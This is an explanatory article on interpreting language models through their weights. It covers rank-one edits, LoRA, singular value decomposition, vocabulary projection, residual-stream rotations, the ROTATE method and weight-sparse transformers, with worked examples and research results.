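# Interpreting trained language models through directions in their weights

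## Weights, directions and what a small change does

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, or parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training and fixed while the model is in use. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. Most research on understanding such models examines what they compute on chosen texts. A smaller body of research examines the weights themselves and aims to work out how a pattern of weights, or a change to them, affects the model's behaviour. If this worked well, someone could download a model and check it for unwanted behaviour before running it, or remove one behaviour without retraining the rest of the model.

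Individual weights in an ordinary model rarely have a clear meaning of their own, so researchers look for directions, which are coordinated changes to many weights at once. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) argues that individual weights do have clear meanings in specially trained models, but accepts that they generally don't in ordinary ones.

### What happens inside a transformer

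Large language models are mostly transformers, and much of the vocabulary for describing them comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. This is the initial value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer updates. Each layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a weight matrix, computes an output from the result, and "writes" that output by adding it to the stream. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and those scores become probabilities.

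Transformers have two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between token positions. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each position separately and pass their intermediate values, called neurons, through a nonlinear function. A common one is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

A model's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes for a particular input. The same weights produce different activations for different texts. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares the weights to a compiled computer program and the activations to the contents of memory while the program runs.

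*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) studies a deliberately small model with four layers and a residual stream 768 numbers wide. The model has 67 million weights. Apart from those in the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back, the weights are in 24 matrices, six per layer.

### Moving a model along a direction

A model's weights, listed one after another, form a single long vector called the parameter vector. Each possible setting of the weights is a point in weight space, which for GPT-3 has 175 billion dimensions. A direction in weight space is a vector with the same number of entries, which give how much to change each weight relative to the others. For example, if a model has only two weights and starts at (3, 5), moving half a step along the direction (1, −2) takes it to (3.5, 4).

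Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, write the output of a model after its weights move along a direction as f(x, W + δd), where f is the model, x the input, W the original weights, d the direction (the paper uses a different letter) and δ the size of the step. A negative δ moves the weights in the opposite direction. They look for directions that strongly affect the outputs for some inputs and have little effect on the rest.

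In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) illustrate the ideal with a hypothetical model that stores the fact that the sky is blue. The weights involved may be scattered over several layers, but Braun and colleagues contend that one vector in weight space implements the fact. Any change to the weights along that vector would change the output on text that calls on the fact, while setting the weights to zero along it should make no difference on any other text. Whether real models can be divided this neatly is an open question, and their experiments were on toy networks for which they already knew the right answer.

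### A rank-one change, worked through

The simplest change to a weight matrix is a rank-one matrix, which comes from two vectors, u and v. Its entry in row i and column j is the i-th number in u times the j-th number in v, and the usual notation for the whole is uvᵀ. If the matrix W turned an input x into Wx, the changed matrix gives

(W + uvᵀ)x = Wx + u(v·x).

Here v·x is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries in v and x. This single number measures how much of v the input contains. The extra output always lies along u, and the dot product sets its size. An input at right angles to v has a dot product of zero, so the change adds nothing to the output, however large u is.

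The matrix W = diag(2, 1) doubles the first entry of a vector and leaves the second alone. With u = (0, 1) and v = (1, 0), adding 0.5uvᵀ to W gives a matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0.5, 1). The output for (1, 0) changes from (2, 0) to (2, 0.5), while the output for (0, 1) stays at (0, 1). The input (3, 1) has a component of 3 along v, so its output changes three times as much, from (6, 1) to (6, 2.5). The output for (−1, 0) changes in the opposite direction, from (−2, 0) to (−2, −0.5).

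Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that some rank-one pieces of their model took part in two unrelated computations, one when the dot product was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative. They also point out that many weights in a trained network are idle on a given input, because they read directions that the current activations do not contain or because they feed a ReLU neuron whose input is negative.

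### Fine-tuning and LoRA adapters

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of data. Subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's gives the direction in weight space in which fine-tuning moved the model. For one matrix, this difference is ΔW = W_post − W_base. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) explain in *Watch the Weights* that if the same activation a reaches that matrix in both models, the two outputs differ by exactly ΔW·a.

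Full fine-tuning can alter every weight. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method that needs fewer computing resources, and many people now use it instead. It freezes the original matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, A and B, so that the layer computes W₀x + BAx. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B is d by r and A is r by k, with r much smaller than d or k. BA is a sum of r rank-one matrices uvᵀ, where each u is a column of B and each vᵀ is the matching row of A. B starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged when training begins.

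A square matrix in GPT-3 can measure 12,288 by 12,288, about 151 million numbers, but a rank-one adapter for it needs only 24,576. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough. Using rank-four adapters on only two kinds of attention matrix shrank the file for a fine-tuned GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Because BA has the same shape as W₀, an engineer can add it to the weights for use and subtract it later to recover the original model.

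This is encouraging for anyone hoping to interpret weights, because it means that a simple change to the weights can usefully change a model's behaviour. It is weaker evidence about ordinary fine-tuning, because LoRA forces the change to have low rank and unconstrained training might not produce a low-rank change.

### Splitting a matrix and putting words to the parts

Full fine-tuning does not deliver its changes in rank-one pieces. Singular value decomposition (SVD) makes them. It writes any matrix as a sum

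σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

in which the singular values σ run from largest to smallest. The u vectors all have length one and stand at right angles to one another, and so do the v vectors. For diag(2, 1) the singular values are 2 and 1, and the singular vectors are simply (1, 0) and (0, 1).

The worked example shows why it helps to have the base model. The SVD of the change alone has one term, with singular value 0.5, u = (0, 1) and v = (1, 0), which exactly matches the change that was made. The SVD of the whole changed matrix has singular values of about 2.08 and 0.96, and its first v vector is about (0.99, 0.15). These values mix the change with the original weights, so nobody would guess from them that someone had added a rank-one matrix.

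Vocabulary projection attaches words to a singular vector, which is otherwise only a list of numbers. The last step of a transformer multiplies the residual stream by the unembedding matrix to score every token, and a researcher can put any other vector of the same length through that step. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies it to the residual stream at an intermediate layer (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the resulting scores as the model's prediction if nothing more were added to the stream.

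The method works for weights too. Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, and the unembedding vectors for "yes", "no" and "maybe" are (0, 1), (0, −1) and (1, 0). The vector u = (0, 1) from the example then scores 1 for "yes", −1 for "no" and 0 for "maybe". If the rank-one change writes to the stream, it therefore pushes the model towards "yes" whenever the input contains v. The projection covers only this direct route from u to the output, and leaves out the effect of later layers that read what the change has written.

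### Superposition

A property that a language model represents is usually called a feature. A space of 768 dimensions holds at most 768 directions that are all at right angles to each other, and a model plausibly needs far more features than that, too many for each to have a direction at right angles to all the others. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

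*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes tiny networks that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were often present together, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When they were rare enough, it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so for vectors of length one the dot product between neighbours is about 0.31. Reading off one feature therefore picks up nearly a third of its neighbour whenever the neighbour is present. This interference does little harm if the two are seldom present together.

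The same overlap limits how selective a weight change can be. If v lies along one corner of the pentagon, the change also acts at 31 percent strength on inputs that contain only a neighbouring feature. Chrisman and colleagues saw this effect in a toy network with five features and two hidden dimensions. Their method found one weight-space direction for each feature. Moving the weights along the first direction mostly changed the outputs for inputs with that feature, but it also slightly changed the outputs for inputs with overlapping features. A large enough step switched off the feature's computation completely.

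Bigger networks should have less interference between features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. But they also have more features to store. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes toy models in which interference is slight when there are few features relative to the number of dimensions and substantial when there are many.

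### The case for studying weights

A model's weights determine what it does with every input, including inputs nobody has tried. Activations exist only after someone has run the model on a text, which is why *Weight Oracles* (2026) calls activation-based methods "fundamentally reactive". Olah argues that understanding a model by going through its responses is hopeless because the space of possible inputs grows exponentially with its number of dimensions, whereas the weights are a finite, though very long, description of the model. Programmers who reverse engineer an unfamiliar operating system face a similar task, and they often succeed.

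The dependence on chosen texts matters most when a behaviour is rare. A sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that splits activations into separate features, can learn only features that occur in its data. Zhong and Raghunathan cite tests by Wu and colleagues on detecting concepts in text, scored by F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. When the share of examples containing the concept dropped from half to 1 percent, the score fell from 0.702 to 0.239 for sparse autoencoders and from 0.695 to 0.038 for principal component analysis, an older statistical method. An auditor looking for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears when the prompt contains a secret trigger, may have no examples at all.

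The other argument is that weights do the computing, while activations are the results. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, an essay from the safety organisation Apollo Research, gives the example of a network with two inputs that happen to lie on a complicated curve in all the available data. The network treats the inputs as unrelated, but the curve still shows up in the activations, and a researcher may well mistake it for something the network has learned.

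In another of the essay's examples, ten neurons together approximate x². Only one direction in their ten-dimensional activation space affects later computation. The next weight matrix determines which direction that is, and it cannot be identified from the activations alone.

These are thought experiments, and readers of the essay objected to them. One replied that checking a feature's effect on the output largely solves the curve problem. The answer was that anyone who does this is already using information about the network's computation, which is all the essay argued for. That seems right, but the essay's objection then applies only to researchers who look at activations in isolation, and many don't.

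Bushnaq and colleagues also object that many activation methods explain a layer by training a simpler stand-in for it, and an engineer can't use an explanation of the stand-in to work out which weights to edit. Their alternative, parameter decomposition, splits the weights themselves into simple parts.

There is also some evidence that weights hold information in an accessible form. *Weight Oracles* cites work from 2020 in which researchers used summary statistics of trained networks' weights to predict how well the networks performed, without running them on any data. The predictions had an R² of at least 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit. But understanding what a network does requires much more information than how well it performs.

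### The case against

Weights are far more numerous than activations. In the small model of Bushnaq and colleagues, the residual stream at one token position has 768 numbers and there are 67 million weights, about 87,000 times as many. The Apollo Research essay, which argues for more work on weights, acknowledges that this is a good reason to prefer activations.

A weight also means little without the activations on either side of it. Olah compares it to the line y = x + 5 in a program, which is meaningless to someone who does not know what x and y stand for. In the worked example, a reader cannot tell from v = (1, 0) alone whether the first entry stands for French text or an open bracket. One commenter on the Apollo Research essay argued that weights alone therefore cannot settle whether a model is safe, because the same weights could be harmless in a classifier for one problem and dangerous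 in a classifier for another. This somewhat weakens the claim that weights determine everything, since they determine the output for each input but not which inputs the model will receive.

A large weight can also have almost no effect because other parts of the model cancel it. The Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) gives an example from a one-layer model. The researchers multiplied together the matrices on the direct path from an input token to the output scores, which gave a single number for how strongly each token promotes each possible next token. For the token "IN", the largest of these numbers belonged to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The cause is probably superposition, since 4,096 tokens have to share a residual stream of 256 dimensions. Other paths through the model lower the score for "utions",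 so the weight barely affects the output, and the small effect it does have makes the predictions worse.

Sometimes the largest weights are informative. In the same model, the largest weights from a feature for Chinese text pointed to pieces of Chinese characters and to the Chinese full stop. Distinguishing this case from the misleading one requires measuring what the weights do on real text.

Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, combine both kinds of evidence. They work with transcoders, wide stand-ins for MLP layers in which only a few features are active at a time. The direct effect of an earlier feature on a later one is a product of two factors:

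(activation of the earlier feature) × (its output vector · the later feature's input vector).

The second factor comes from fixed weights, so it is the same for every text. The first depends on the text, and when it is zero, even a strong connection has no effect. Golimblevskaia and colleagues use the fixed factor, along with vocabulary projections, to propose tokens that should activate a feature, keeping only unusually strong connections. They then run the model and discard every token that fails to activate the feature. For features that respond to particular tokens, the resulting descriptions were at least as good as those from existing methods. For features that depend on context, they had to run the model over a large set of texts and use the activations to trace which earlier tokens had contributed.

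## Reading one model's weight matrices: singular vectors and rotations

Vocabulary projection also works on a single model, without subtracting a base version, because many of the vectors in its weight matrices have the same dimension as the residual stream. Each neuron in an MLP layer has an input vector, whose dot product with the stream determines how strongly the neuron fires. It also has an output vector, which the layer adds to the stream in proportion to the neuron's activation. Projecting either vector onto the vocabulary gives a ranked list of words without running the model on any text.

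### Projecting weights onto the vocabulary

Earlier work had done this for the output vectors of MLP neurons. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended it to the input vectors and the attention layers, mostly in GPT-2 medium, a model with 345 million weights. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. Each head has a query-key matrix, which determines which earlier tokens it attends to, and a value-output matrix, which determines what it writes to the stream. Dar and colleagues multiplied these matrices on both sides by the token embeddings, which gives a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. A large entry in a value-output table means that attending to one token promotes the other.

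The largest entries often made sense, with some of the model's 384 heads pairing words by gender and others by geography, spelling or part of speech. But Dar and colleagues chose these heads by hand. They picked their examples of interpretable neurons at random from only the roughly 5 percent whose input and output vectors shared at least 15 percent of their top 100 tokens. The examples show that some weights can be read this way, but not how many.

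They also compared the projections with the model's activations on 60 film reviews. For each layer, they counted how many of the residual stream's 100 highest-scoring tokens were also in the top 100 for the layer's most active weight vectors. The overlap was larger than with a randomly chosen residual stream vector, so the projections reflect what a layer is doing, at least to some extent.

### Singular vectors as groups of tokens

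Later in 2022, two other researchers projected individual GPT-2 neurons onto the vocabulary and found that most gave jumbled lists of tokens. They had more success with singular vectors. They computed the SVD of a value-output or MLP matrix, took the singular vectors with the same dimension as the residual stream, and listed the highest-scoring tokens for each.

In one head in layer 22 of GPT-2 medium, the top words for the second singular vector were about writing, those for the next two were about recording, and those for the seventh were about social media. In another head, one singular vector had words for fire at one end and words for ice at the other. Random matrices produced no such groups.

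The researchers then labelled 960 singular vectors by hand, 40 from the input matrix of each MLP layer. They counted a vector as interpretable if roughly 70 to 80 percent of its top tokens fitted one theme. Most vectors in the late layers were interpretable, but most in the first few layers were not. The top tokens for a matrix's first singular vector were usually just the most common or rarest tokens.

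The researchers also used GPT-3 to label the vectors, which was faster but less reliable because GPT-3 tended to invent themes for meaningless lists. When they labelled by hand, they found that vectors with smaller singular values were harder to interpret, but GPT-3's labels showed no decline in interpretability over the first 30 vectors.

An SVD writes a matrix as a sum of terms of the form σuvᵀ, so subtracting one term deletes its singular vector. Deleting the "fire" vector made the model less likely to write "fire" after a prompt that called for it, and had a larger effect than deleting other vectors. But deleting a vector from one layer rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, apparently because several layers do similar work.

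*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) applies SVD to the unembedding matrix, whose singular vectors directly give a score for each token. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) applies it to the attention heads of CLIP, a model that relates images to text.

Readers of the 2022 work raised several doubts. One pointed to latent semantic analysis, an old document-search technique that takes the SVD of a table of how often each word occurs in each document. It also produces sensible groups of words, without a language model. So a sensible list of tokens may only show that the weights reflect which words tend to occur together. Others questioned whether SVD picks the right axes.

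### Rotating the residual stream

The axes in which a model's developers happen to store the residual stream make no difference to its output. Suppose an engineer rotates every vector in the stream by the same orthogonal matrix Q, which preserves all lengths and angles. To compensate, the engineer replaces each matrix W_out that writes to the stream with QW_out, and each matrix W_in that reads from it with W_inQᵀ. The token embeddings count as writing to the stream and the unembedding matrix as reading from it. Where a layer used to compute W_in x, it now computes

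W_inQᵀ(Qx) = W_in x,

which is the same. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved that the whole transformer then gives the same output for every input. The rotation has to cover all the matrices that touch the stream at once, as *ARO* (2026) also explains.

The proof has a condition concerning the normalisation layers, which rescale the stream before each layer uses it. RMSNorm, which many recent models use, divides the vector by a measure of its length, which rotation doesn't change. But RMSNorm often also multiplies each coordinate by its own learned scale, which depends on the axes, so the engineer must first absorb these scales into the next weight matrix, as *QuaRot* (2024) describes. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates. According to *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026), this step singles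 out the direction in which all coordinates are equal, so an arbitrary rotation would change the result. Ashkboos and colleagues avoid this by folding the subtraction into the neighbouring matrices, which turns LayerNorm into RMSNorm without affecting the output.

Ashkboos and colleagues used this symmetry to shrink models. They chose rotations that moved the least important part of the stream into the last few coordinates, then deleted those coordinates. They could remove up to 25 percent of the weights of Llama-2 70B while keeping 99 percent of its performance on a set of test tasks.

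A single coordinate of the residual stream therefore has no meaning of its own, and a direction has meaning only relative to the matrices that write and read it. In the earlier two-dimensional example, u and the unembedding vector for "yes" are both (0, 1). A quarter turn moves both to (−1, 0), which changes the numbers in u but leaves its score for "yes" at 1.

Rotating the residual stream doesn't change vocabulary projections. A weight matrix's singular values also stay the same, and its singular vectors rotate with the stream. Absorbing the learned normalization scales into a matrix generally changes its singular vectors, so a researcher has to decide whether to do so before computing the SVD.

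An MLP layer applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so rotating the layer's neurons among themselves would usually change the model's output. This gives researchers some reason to study individual neurons, even though many respond to several unrelated things.

Dar and colleagues used the vocabulary as a common reference to compare two copies of BERT, an older language model, trained from different random starting weights. When they correlated the raw weight vectors, the layers of the two copies matched at random. After they projected the vectors onto the shared vocabulary, each layer mostly matched the same layer in the other copy.

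### When singular vectors have meaning

The axes that SVD picks are perpendicular and ordered by size, but neither property guarantees meaning. Suppose a matrix reads two features whose directions, f and g, have length one and are 60 degrees apart, and writes them to two perpendicular outputs, e₁ and e₂:

W = e₁fᵀ + e₂gᵀ.

The input-side singular vectors are f + g and f − g, scaled to length one, with singular values of about 1.22 and 0.71, and neither vector is a feature.

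If two singular values are equal, the choice of axes is arbitrary. For the matrix diag(1, 1), the singular vectors can be (1, 0) and (0, 1) or any other pair of perpendicular unit vectors. Nearly equal values cause a similar problem, because a tiny amount of noise can turn the axes by a large angle. For example, changing the two zeros in that matrix to 0.001 forces the singular vectors to be (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, which are 45 degrees from (1, 0) and (0, 1). One reader suspected that this had happened in the GPT-2 heads. The researchers replied that their graph had made the singular values look closer together than they were, and that the values fell off roughly exponentially.

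*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) gives a better account of why SVD often works anyway, at least for attention. It describes a toy network trained to store 20 features in 10 dimensions. The network's one attention head had to attend to a token whenever that token contained one particular feature and the attending token contained another. After training, the head's query-key matrix had a single large singular value, and the corresponding singular vectors lined up with the two features. The other 18 features had become orthogonal to both.

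That partly answers the problem with f and g, because training seems to push apart the features that a head needs to distinguish. The result also held in a network with 100 features and 20 pairs to attend to. Franco and colleagues also proved that, for one pair, the alignment is exact if the features are spread evenly in all directions, and approximate if they interfere only a little.

Nobody knows the true feature directions in a real language model, so the researchers tested a consequence of the theory. If an attention head's singular vectors match its features, a few of them should account for most of the attention the head pays to a given token. The researchers studied heads in Pythia-160M, a small language model, that help it work out which of two names should complete a sentence. Typically, one to four singular vectors accounted for most of the attention. The effect disappeared when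 the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors and kept the singular values.

The largest contributions often came from the smallest singular values, so reading only the singular vectors with the largest values can miss them. The 2022 researchers had no success interpreting query-key matrices and guessed that these matrices handle syntax more than meaning. The new results suggest that the problem may have been using the vocabulary to read the singular vectors, rather than the vectors themselves. But Franco and colleagues did not identify the features in Pythia. They also note that some features must share singular vectors when a head uses more features than it has dimensions.

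A singular value measures how much a matrix would stretch an input, but not how often the model produces such inputs. Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, therefore ran Google's small Gemma-2-2B model on Wikipedia text and measured how much of each matrix's output lay along its singular vectors. For the MLP output matrices in the layers they list, the average was only 1.2 to 1.6 percent per vector, after subtracting the figure for random directions. Cutting each matrix into blocks of columns and taking the SVD of each block gave averages above 10 percent in all but the last layer.

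This comparison favours the blocks, though. Singular vectors of the whole matrix are perpendicular, so their shares can't add up to more than 100 percent. Vectors from different blocks can point the same way, so their shares can include the same output several times. The default settings imply 36 vectors per MLP matrix, and the shares of 36 perpendicular vectors can average at most 2.8 percent, so the ordinary singular vectors may have done rather well.

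### Learning a rotation

Another option is to drop the SVD's constraints and search for a rotation that simplifies the network in some other way. A 2022 proposal aimed to do this using a layer's Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In an ordinary network, most entries are well away from zero, so changing one activation affects almost every activation in the next layer.

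The idea was to insert a rotation followed by its inverse between two layers, which leaves the network's output unchanged. Treating the rotation as part of the activations and its inverse as part of the next layer describes the same network in new axes. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation to make the Jacobian as sparse as possible, on average, over the training inputs. If it succeeds, each new coordinate affects only a few outputs.

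The author tried this on a three-layer network that classifies handwritten digits. The middle layer's Jacobian became much sparser, but those of the first and last layers could hardly be made sparser. The results were preliminary, and sparsity alone doesn't show that the new axes mean anything. One reader suggested finding the sparsest axes for two successive layers separately and checking whether the first layer's output axes matched the second layer's input axes. The two sets of axes should roughly match if they reflect something real about the network. The author doubted that they would match.

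Superposition is a more basic problem, because a rotation of an n-dimensional space provides only n axes. For instance, no rotation of a plane can give each of the five features in the pentagon its own axis. The author accepted this objection but still thought there was room to make the Jacobian sparser. SVD has the same limitation, since it can't return more vectors than the rank of the matrix, whereas parameter decomposition allows more rank-one parts than that.

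### ROTATE

A small example shows what a good rotation could achieve. Suppose two neurons have the output vectors

n₁ = (a + b)/√2 and n₂ = (a − b)/√2,

where a and b are perpendicular, have length one and each promote a single token, "dog" for a and "court" for b. The list for n₁ has both words at the top, and the list for n₂ has "dog" at the top and "court" at the bottom. A 45-degree rotation separates them, because (n₁ + n₂)/√2 = a and (n₁ − n₂)/√2 = b. SVD can't find this rotation. The two neuron vectors are already perpendicular and equally long, so the singular values are equal and every rotation is as good as any other.

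What distinguishes a and b from the mixtures is how their token scores are spread out. Kurtosis measures this. If z is the score of a token, μ the average score and s the standard deviation, then

Kurt(z) = average of ((z − μ)/s)⁴ − 3.

Kurtosis is zero for a bell curve and large when a few scores lie far from the rest. In a vocabulary of 100 tokens, a and b might each give one token a score of 1 and the others 0. Kurtosis is then about 95 for both a and b, but only 45 for n₁ and 47 for n₂. Rotating the vectors to maximize kurtosis would therefore recover a and b.

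Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, built a method called ROTATE on this idea. They first checked that kurtosis is a useful signal, using neurons in two language models that other researchers had already found to strongly promote a single concept. The median such neuron had higher kurtosis than 90 percent of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers in one model, and 95 percent in the other.

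ROTATE works on one weight vector at a time, so it can't combine two neurons as in the example. Starting from a vector w, it looks for a rotated vector v that minimises

L = −λ log(1 + Kurt(vU)) + 1 − cos(v, w),

where U is the unembedding matrix. The first term rewards high kurtosis, and λ sets how much weight it gets. The rest penalises turning away from w. Without that penalty, the search could settle on any direction with a few extreme tokens, whether or not it had anything to do with the neuron.

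The rotation matrix is I − 2hhᵀ/‖h‖², where I is the identity matrix and h is a randomly initialized vector trained by gradient descent. Strictly speaking, this is a reflection. Avrahamy and colleagues tried combining two reflections to make a true rotation and saw no improvement.

They call the resulting v a vocabulary channel. To find more channels, they mask the tokens with the most extreme scores, so that the kurtosis calculation ignores them, and start again from w. They do this 50 times for each weight vector. Without masking, the search kept returning to the same channel, so in a test with 20 rounds the channels accounted for 19 percent of the length of w, compared with 78 percent with masking. They also had to mask "glitch tokens" from the start. These tokens rarely appeared in the model's training data, and their unusual embeddings would otherwise attract the search.

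One neuron in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B-it seems to do two jobs, depending on the sign of its activation, and its channels help identify them. Neurons in this model have two input vectors. The first, called the gate, controls whether the neuron fires, and the second determines whether its activation is positive or negative. In this neuron, both vectors have a channel for words like "negative" and another for "until". The activation is positive on technical text about plus and minus signs, where the neuron's output promotes words such as "positive" and "negative". It is negative on phrases like "it wasn't until 1817", where the output promotes "wasn't", "until" and "waiting".

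### Testing the channels

Avrahamy and colleagues sampled 100 neurons from each of two layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it. A language model wrote a description of each gate channel, based on its top 50 tokens and on texts that matched it. Finding the channels, unlike describing them, required no text.

To test whether a description was faithful, the researchers had a language model write 40 texts that fitted it and 40 that didn't. The channel passed if the neuron fired significantly more strongly on the first set. To test completeness, they took texts on which the neuron fired strongly and picked the channel that best matched each one. A language model then chose that channel's description from a list of five, so guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. For comparison, they used the sparse autoencoder features most closely aligned with the neuron's weights. They described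 these features in two ways, and the table shows the better of the two.

| Model and layer | Faithful: ROTATE | Faithful: autoencoder | Faithful: chance | Complete: ROTATE | Complete: autoencoder | Complete: chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 18 | 71% | 49% | 25% | 55% | 44% | 20% |
| Llama, layer 22 | 58% | 46% | 20% | 49% | 41% | 20% |
| Gemma, layer 4 | 46% | 34% | 17% | 55% | 42% | 20% |
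| Gemma, layer 18 | 47% | 37% | 24% | 60% | 49% | 20% |

ROTATE did better everywhere, but more than half of the channel descriptions for Gemma failed the faithfulness test. The rotation seems to be necessary. A simpler method, which repeatedly took the top 50 tokens of the unrotated vector and masked them before taking the next 50, scored 10 percent for faithfulness and 4 percent for completeness on 20 Gemma neurons.

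The channels are also fairly stable across random starting points. In four runs, each from a different one, matched channels had an average cosine similarity of 0.9.

A stable channel could still be an artifact of the search, and one result raises this concern. In a sample of Gemma neurons, 97 percent of the channels' top tokens were outside the top 200 for the original weight vector. Their median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000. Avrahamy and colleagues take this to mean that ROTATE reveals tokens that ordinary projection never reaches. But the neuron as a whole hardly promotes or suppresses tokens near the middle of the original list. The word lists alone can't establish that the neuron has much to do with those tokens, so the case for ROTATE depends on the tests of the neuron's behaviour.

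In some of those tests, the researchers removed a channel from the weights. Removing the channel that best matched a text made the neuron's activation on that text drop towards zero, while removing a different channel left it almost unchanged. Part of this contrast is built into the test, because they had matched each text to the channel that gave the largest dot product with it. They also removed channels from output vectors and had the model put the altered vectors into words. Removing a channel made its own top tokens 87 to 90 percent less frequent. Removing a different channel made those tokens 14 to 24 percent more frequent on average, with large variation between cases.

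The channel descriptions can also be merged into a description of the whole neuron. For 150 Llama neurons, Avrahamy and colleagues compared the merged descriptions with ones that other researchers had generated from the texts that activated each neuron most strongly. On texts ranked between 100th and 500th for activation, a language model judge preferred the ROTATE description 63 to 69 percent of the time. Against another baseline, which combined strongly activating texts with ordinary vocabulary projection, ROTATE was nearly tied on the top 100 texts and did better on lower-ranked ones. This makes sense because a method based on a neuron's strongest responses will tend to miss what the neuron does when it responds less strongly.

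Processing one layer takes about 3.8 hours on a single high-end graphics processor for Gemma and 6.7 hours for Llama.

### Limits of reading through the vocabulary

Vocabulary projection assumes that a direction in the middle of the model means roughly what it would mean at the end, which is more plausible in some layers than in others. Avrahamy and colleagues chose middle and late layers of Llama for their main tests because the residual stream is most closely aligned with the unembedding matrix there. Completeness was 36 percent in layer 8 and 55 percent in layer 18. Gemma uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them, which makes projection easier to justify in its early layers. Even so, the scores didn't rise steadily with depth, and completeness in layer 24 was 37 percent.

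Some of what a model does also has little to do with particular words. Avrahamy and colleagues cite earlier work on neurons that adjust the model's confidence in its prediction and neurons that track a token's position in the text. These neurons work through directions that barely change any token's score relative to the others, so a search for extreme token scores will miss them.

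## Whether individual weights have a meaning

Changing a single weight moves a model along one coordinate axis of weight space. Adding δ to the weight in row i and column j of a matrix adds δ times the j-th input to the i-th output. This is a rank-one change in which u and v each contain a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The axis therefore has a clear meaning only if input j and output i both have one.

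An individual weight in an ordinary transformer usually has no meaning on its own. Nearly every weight matrix reads from or writes to the residual stream, whose individual coordinates have no meaning. For example, rotating the stream by 45 degrees and adjusting the weights to match can change a neuron's input weights from (2, 0) to (1.41, 1.41) without changing the model's output.

Only the first pair contains a zero, though. If developers force most of a model's weights to be zero during training, they rule out most rotations, because a rotation usually turns zeros into other numbers. The nonzero weights might then have meanings of their own.

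### Important weights without a clear meaning

Some individual weights strongly affect how well an ordinary model works. Apple's *The Super Weight* reports that altering a very small number of weights can leave a model unable to write coherent text. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) deleted the weights of this kind already known in OLMo-1B, a small model. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose 3,663-fold. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test fell from 61 to 27 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing.

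But these important weights have no topic or function that anyone can name. Nine weights in OLMo-1B produced the largest activation spikes on all 1,000 text samples that Subramanian and colleagues tried, so they matter whatever the text is about. They also don't work as controls for the model's behaviour. Training only the 100 largest weights, or only the 8,192 largest, reduced accuracy to chance, while training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the MLP output matrices raised accuracy to 64 percent.

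Training other weights in the same matrix can largely compensate for the loss of a super weight. The forum post *Superweight Surgery* deleted a super weight from OLMo-1B and trained a rank-one patch to a single row of the matrix. The patch recovered about 93 percent of the lost performance without restoring the deleted weight.

### Models with few nonzero weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, and gradually reduced how many they kept. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

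They then wrote 20 simple tasks and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one with everything else frozen at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models (ordinary models with few zero weights) that predicted text equally well. In one task, the model had to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron responds to both kinds of mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The neurons and attention channels involved have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the task uses nine of them.

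These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to work for the most capable models. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, still describes interpretability beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as a challenge.

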